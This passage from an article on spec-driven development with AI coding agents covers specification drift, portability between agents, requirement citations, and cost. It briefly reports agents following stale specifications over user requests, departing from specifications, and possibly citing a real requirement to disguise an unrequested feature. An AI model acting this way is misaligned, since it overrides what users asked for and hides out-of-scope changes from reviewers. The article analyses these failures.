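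People depart most clearly from advice on writing specifications when they include implementation detail. Users of OpenSpec and Spec Kit are instructed to describe what to build and leave out how to build it. Six of the eight toolmakers followed that rule, but 11 of the 13 other interviewees included implementation detail at least sometimes. Some did so because the agent could not otherwise know about a company's internal systems. Agarwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label a sample of 1,000 files and estimated that 77.6% of specifications contain implementation detail. Of those, 75% name particular functions, classes, file paths, data structures or library versions.

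Toolmakers also mostly kept their specifications up to date, while other users were divided. Ten of the 21 interviewees maintained a current specification, six kept a growing record of past changes, and three discarded specifications after use. In the repositories, most files had only one commit, meaning one recorded version:

| Type of specification | Files with a single commit |
|---|---|
| All files in the sample | 81.5% |
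| OpenSpec, completed changes | 95.4% |
| OpenSpec, changes in progress | 84.2% |
| OpenSpec, current behaviour | 47.4% |
| Spec Kit | 74% |
| Kiro, Amazon's tool | 74% |

The overall figure may make neglect look more common than it is. Historical records of completed changes make up about half the sample and don't need updating. Without them, the share falls to about 67%. OpenSpec also moves a file when a change is complete, and the researchers' count omits any commits from before the move. Specifications also need no revision if their features haven't changed. Measuring how many specifications are out of date would require comparing them with the code.

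Teams also write specifications mostly for new features, which account for an estimated 82% of the files. Interviewees commonly skipped the specification process for small tasks, bugs and urgent repairs. This saves time but makes specifications harder to keep current, because a quick repair can change how the program behaves without anyone updating the specification.

Few people check the specifications closely. Of the 13 interviewees who weren't toolmakers, three read them in full, six read them partially, and four left most of the review to other agents. In the repositories, 98.3% of the files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines. Some teams may have discussed their specifications outside the public repositories.

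### Drift, and why old text misleads an agent

Code and specification can disagree for two reasons. The agent may fail to follow the specification, for example by writing a 60-minute timeout where the specification requires 30. Or the specification may go stale because the team later chose 60 minutes and nobody updated it. Eight interviewees described the first problem and seven described the second. A test can reveal the disagreement, but it can't show whether the code or the specification is right.

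Outdated documents are an old problem in software, but coding agents make them more harmful. A programmer who has worked on the website for years may remember that the timeout changed, but an agent often starts a session knowing only what is in the project's files. If it trusts the old specification when adding a warning two minutes before logout, the warning will appear after 28 minutes, half an hour too early. It might also change the timeout back to 30 minutes to match the specification. In the earlier experiment with altered specifications, SpecCoder likewise followed the specification over the request.

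O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* describes a related danger. A model that reads old designs, abandoned plans and current code together may be unable to tell current requirements from historical notes, and may blend the two. The article argues from experience and gives no measurements. But the conditions for this confusion are common, since the OpenSpec repositories in the study contain 19,067 records of completed changes and only 6,644 specifications of current behaviour.

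Specifications that include implementation details probably become outdated sooner. If a programmer renames a function, any specification that mentions the old name becomes wrong, even though the software behaves as before. None of the interviewees mentioned this problem. Changes can also affect distant parts of a project, and one interviewee noted that a small change might be related to ten other features.

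Automatic checks help only partly. When Spec Kit's "converge" command finds a gap between the code and the specification, it adds tasks for the coding agent, so in the timeout example it could add a task to restore the old 30-minute limit. One toolmaker found that a command for checking code against its specification worked only about half the time. Even with a reliable check, a person would need to decide whether to change the code or the specification.

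### Handing a specification to a different agent

If a specification is used for years, the agent that wrote it may be replaced in that time. GitHub advertises that Spec Kit users can switch among 30 agents with a single command. Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, tested whether a specification works equally well after such a switch.

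They asked several agents for a program that translates database scripts from Oracle's dialect of SQL, a database language, into PostgreSQL's. Each agent wrote its own specification and built the program from it. Some then built the program from another agent's specification. The researchers ran the programs on 1,802 Oracle scripts and compared the results with existing PostgreSQL versions. In the table, both similarity scores run from 0 to 1:

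| Program built by | Specification written by | Valid SQL | Similar wording | Similar structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Kiro | 33.7% | 0.365 | 0.207 |
| Kiro | Gemini | 43.5% | 0.710 | 0.310 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 45.5% | 0.730 | 0.690 |
| Gemini | Kiro (first run) | 0% | 0.680 | 0.080 |
| Gemini | Kiro (second run) | 2.3% | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Copilot | Copilot | 43.5% | 0.750 | 0.257 |
| Copilot | Kiro | 43.4% | 0.690 | 0.550 |
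| Copilot | Gemini | 63.0% | 0.665 | 0.514 |

Kiro's specification had about 1,597 lines and Gemini's about 193, but the longer one had no general advantage. Kiro did better on all three measures with Gemini's specification than with its own. Copilot produced more valid SQL with Gemini's specification but scored slightly higher on both kinds of similarity with Kiro's. This comparison can't show that shorter specifications are better, because the two were written by different agents and differed in more than length.

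Small differences in the table mean little. Gemini's two runs on Kiro's specification gave wording scores of 0.68 and 0.035, and Grynets and colleagues report only one run for each of the other combinations. In a separate test with tuned settings, Kiro produced 57.8% valid SQL from its own specification, compared with 33.7% here. The most dependable result is that Gemini produced almost no valid SQL from Kiro's specification in either run.

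When Gemini first rewrote Kiro's specification in its preferred form, valid SQL rose to 43.6%. Rewriting adds no information about the task, so Kiro's text probably already contained much of what Gemini needed, but in a form that Gemini used badly. The same step lowered Copilot's result from 43.4% to 14.1%. When the agents searched the specification instead of reading it whole, the results were 13.8% for Gemini and 43.5% for Copilot.

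These results are a problem for treating a specification as a contract, because a contract in Meyer's sense means the same thing to everyone who relies on it, while a prose specification can work for one agent and fail for another. A contract that has to be independent of its reader needs parts that a computer can check, such as tests or executable postconditions, and the team should rerun those checks whenever it changes agents. Prose can still transfer well in simpler cases, as the short plans did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

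### Tracing each line to a requirement

When a requirement changes, somebody has to find the code that depends on it. One approach is to make the agent label the code as it writes. In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) tested traceSDD, a tool that numbers each requirement and makes the agent cite a number, such as `REQ-003.1.2`, in a comment on every significant line.

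Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for 20 Python tasks and GLM-5-turbo for 50, with three independent attempts at each task under each condition. Panda removed the comments and measured how similar the first attempt was to the other two, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Specification and code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered requirements, no citations in the code | 0.745 | 0.644 |
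| Numbered requirements, cited in the code | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| OpenSpec format | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| Spec Kit format | 0.460 | 0.434 |

Citations made the models' output less repeatable. Every program passed its tests, so the differences were in how the models wrote the code. With GLM-5-turbo, the effect was largest on easy and small tasks and was not statistically significant on hard or large ones.

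Panda's explanation is that the model has to choose where to place each citation and chooses differently each time. But the citations are in comments, which the similarity score ignores, so their placement can't lower the score directly. Requiring citations must have changed the code itself, perhaps because the model arranged its lines so that each matched a requirement.

In exchange, a simple program can find any citation of a requirement that doesn't exist. Panda planted unrequested additions in the code, such as extra functions. The check caught 86.4% of them in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's, with no false alarms. The test was easy because the planted lines usually cited invented requirement numbers, which the check is designed to detect. It missed additions with no citation. It would also miss an unwanted feature if the agent that added it cited a real requirement, as an agent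 might.

Citations could still help with upkeep. When a requirement changes, searching for its number finds the lines to review. If a team deletes a requirement, the check flags any code that still cites it. But the check would miss the stale timeout, because a line that changes from 30 to 60 can keep the same valid citation.

### Cost, review and ignored instructions

Böckeler tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025 and found both too cumbersome for the tasks. Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories (short descriptions of what somebody wants) with 16 acceptance criteria. Böckeler never finished a medium-sized feature with Spec Kit, and thought ordinary AI-assisted coding could have produced it in the time spent running the process and reviewing the files. Marmelab's *Spec-Driven Development* (2025) compares the method to waterfall development, the old practice of completing the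 design before coding, and mentions a developer who used Spec Kit just to display the current date.

GitHub now recommends a shorter path for small features, though it still has five steps. Defenders also argue that planning saves rework, and seven of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees reported such savings or lower token use. But 14 said token costs were a problem. One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and that it could not prove the code was better. This is one team's account, but it compares the two methods directly, which most of the interviewees couldn't do.

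Böckeler also found Spec Kit's files repetitive and would rather have reviewed code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) treats checking at every phase as part of the user's job, so reviewing is central to the method. Toolmakers reply that reading a concise specification can replace the harder work of reading code. Five interviewees, four of them toolmakers, reported less review or mental effort. Six others, one of them a toolmaker, reported a heavier review load. Specifications are also often not concise. The median Spec Kit specification has 1,286 words, not counting the plan and tasks, and a reader who finishes it may still miss its errors.

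The extra files also did not guarantee that agents would follow instructions. In Böckeler's trial, Spec Kit produced notes describing existing classes, and the agent mistook the notes for instructions and wrote the classes again. At other times it went too far in following a rule in the constitution. The problem appears to have persisted in 2026, judging by the eight interviewees who described agents departing from specifications and by the controlled tests of coding models.

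The best evidence for the method is that 18 of the 21 interviewees said specifications made agents more reliable. But they had volunteered for the study and could not separate this benefit from improvements in the models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that part of it may come from developers working out their goals before handing over the task. If so, a team might gain much of the benefit even by writing a specification and then discarding it. To test this, they propose comparing the same tasks under three conditions: the agent receives a specification, the developer writes one but withholds it, or nobody writes one.
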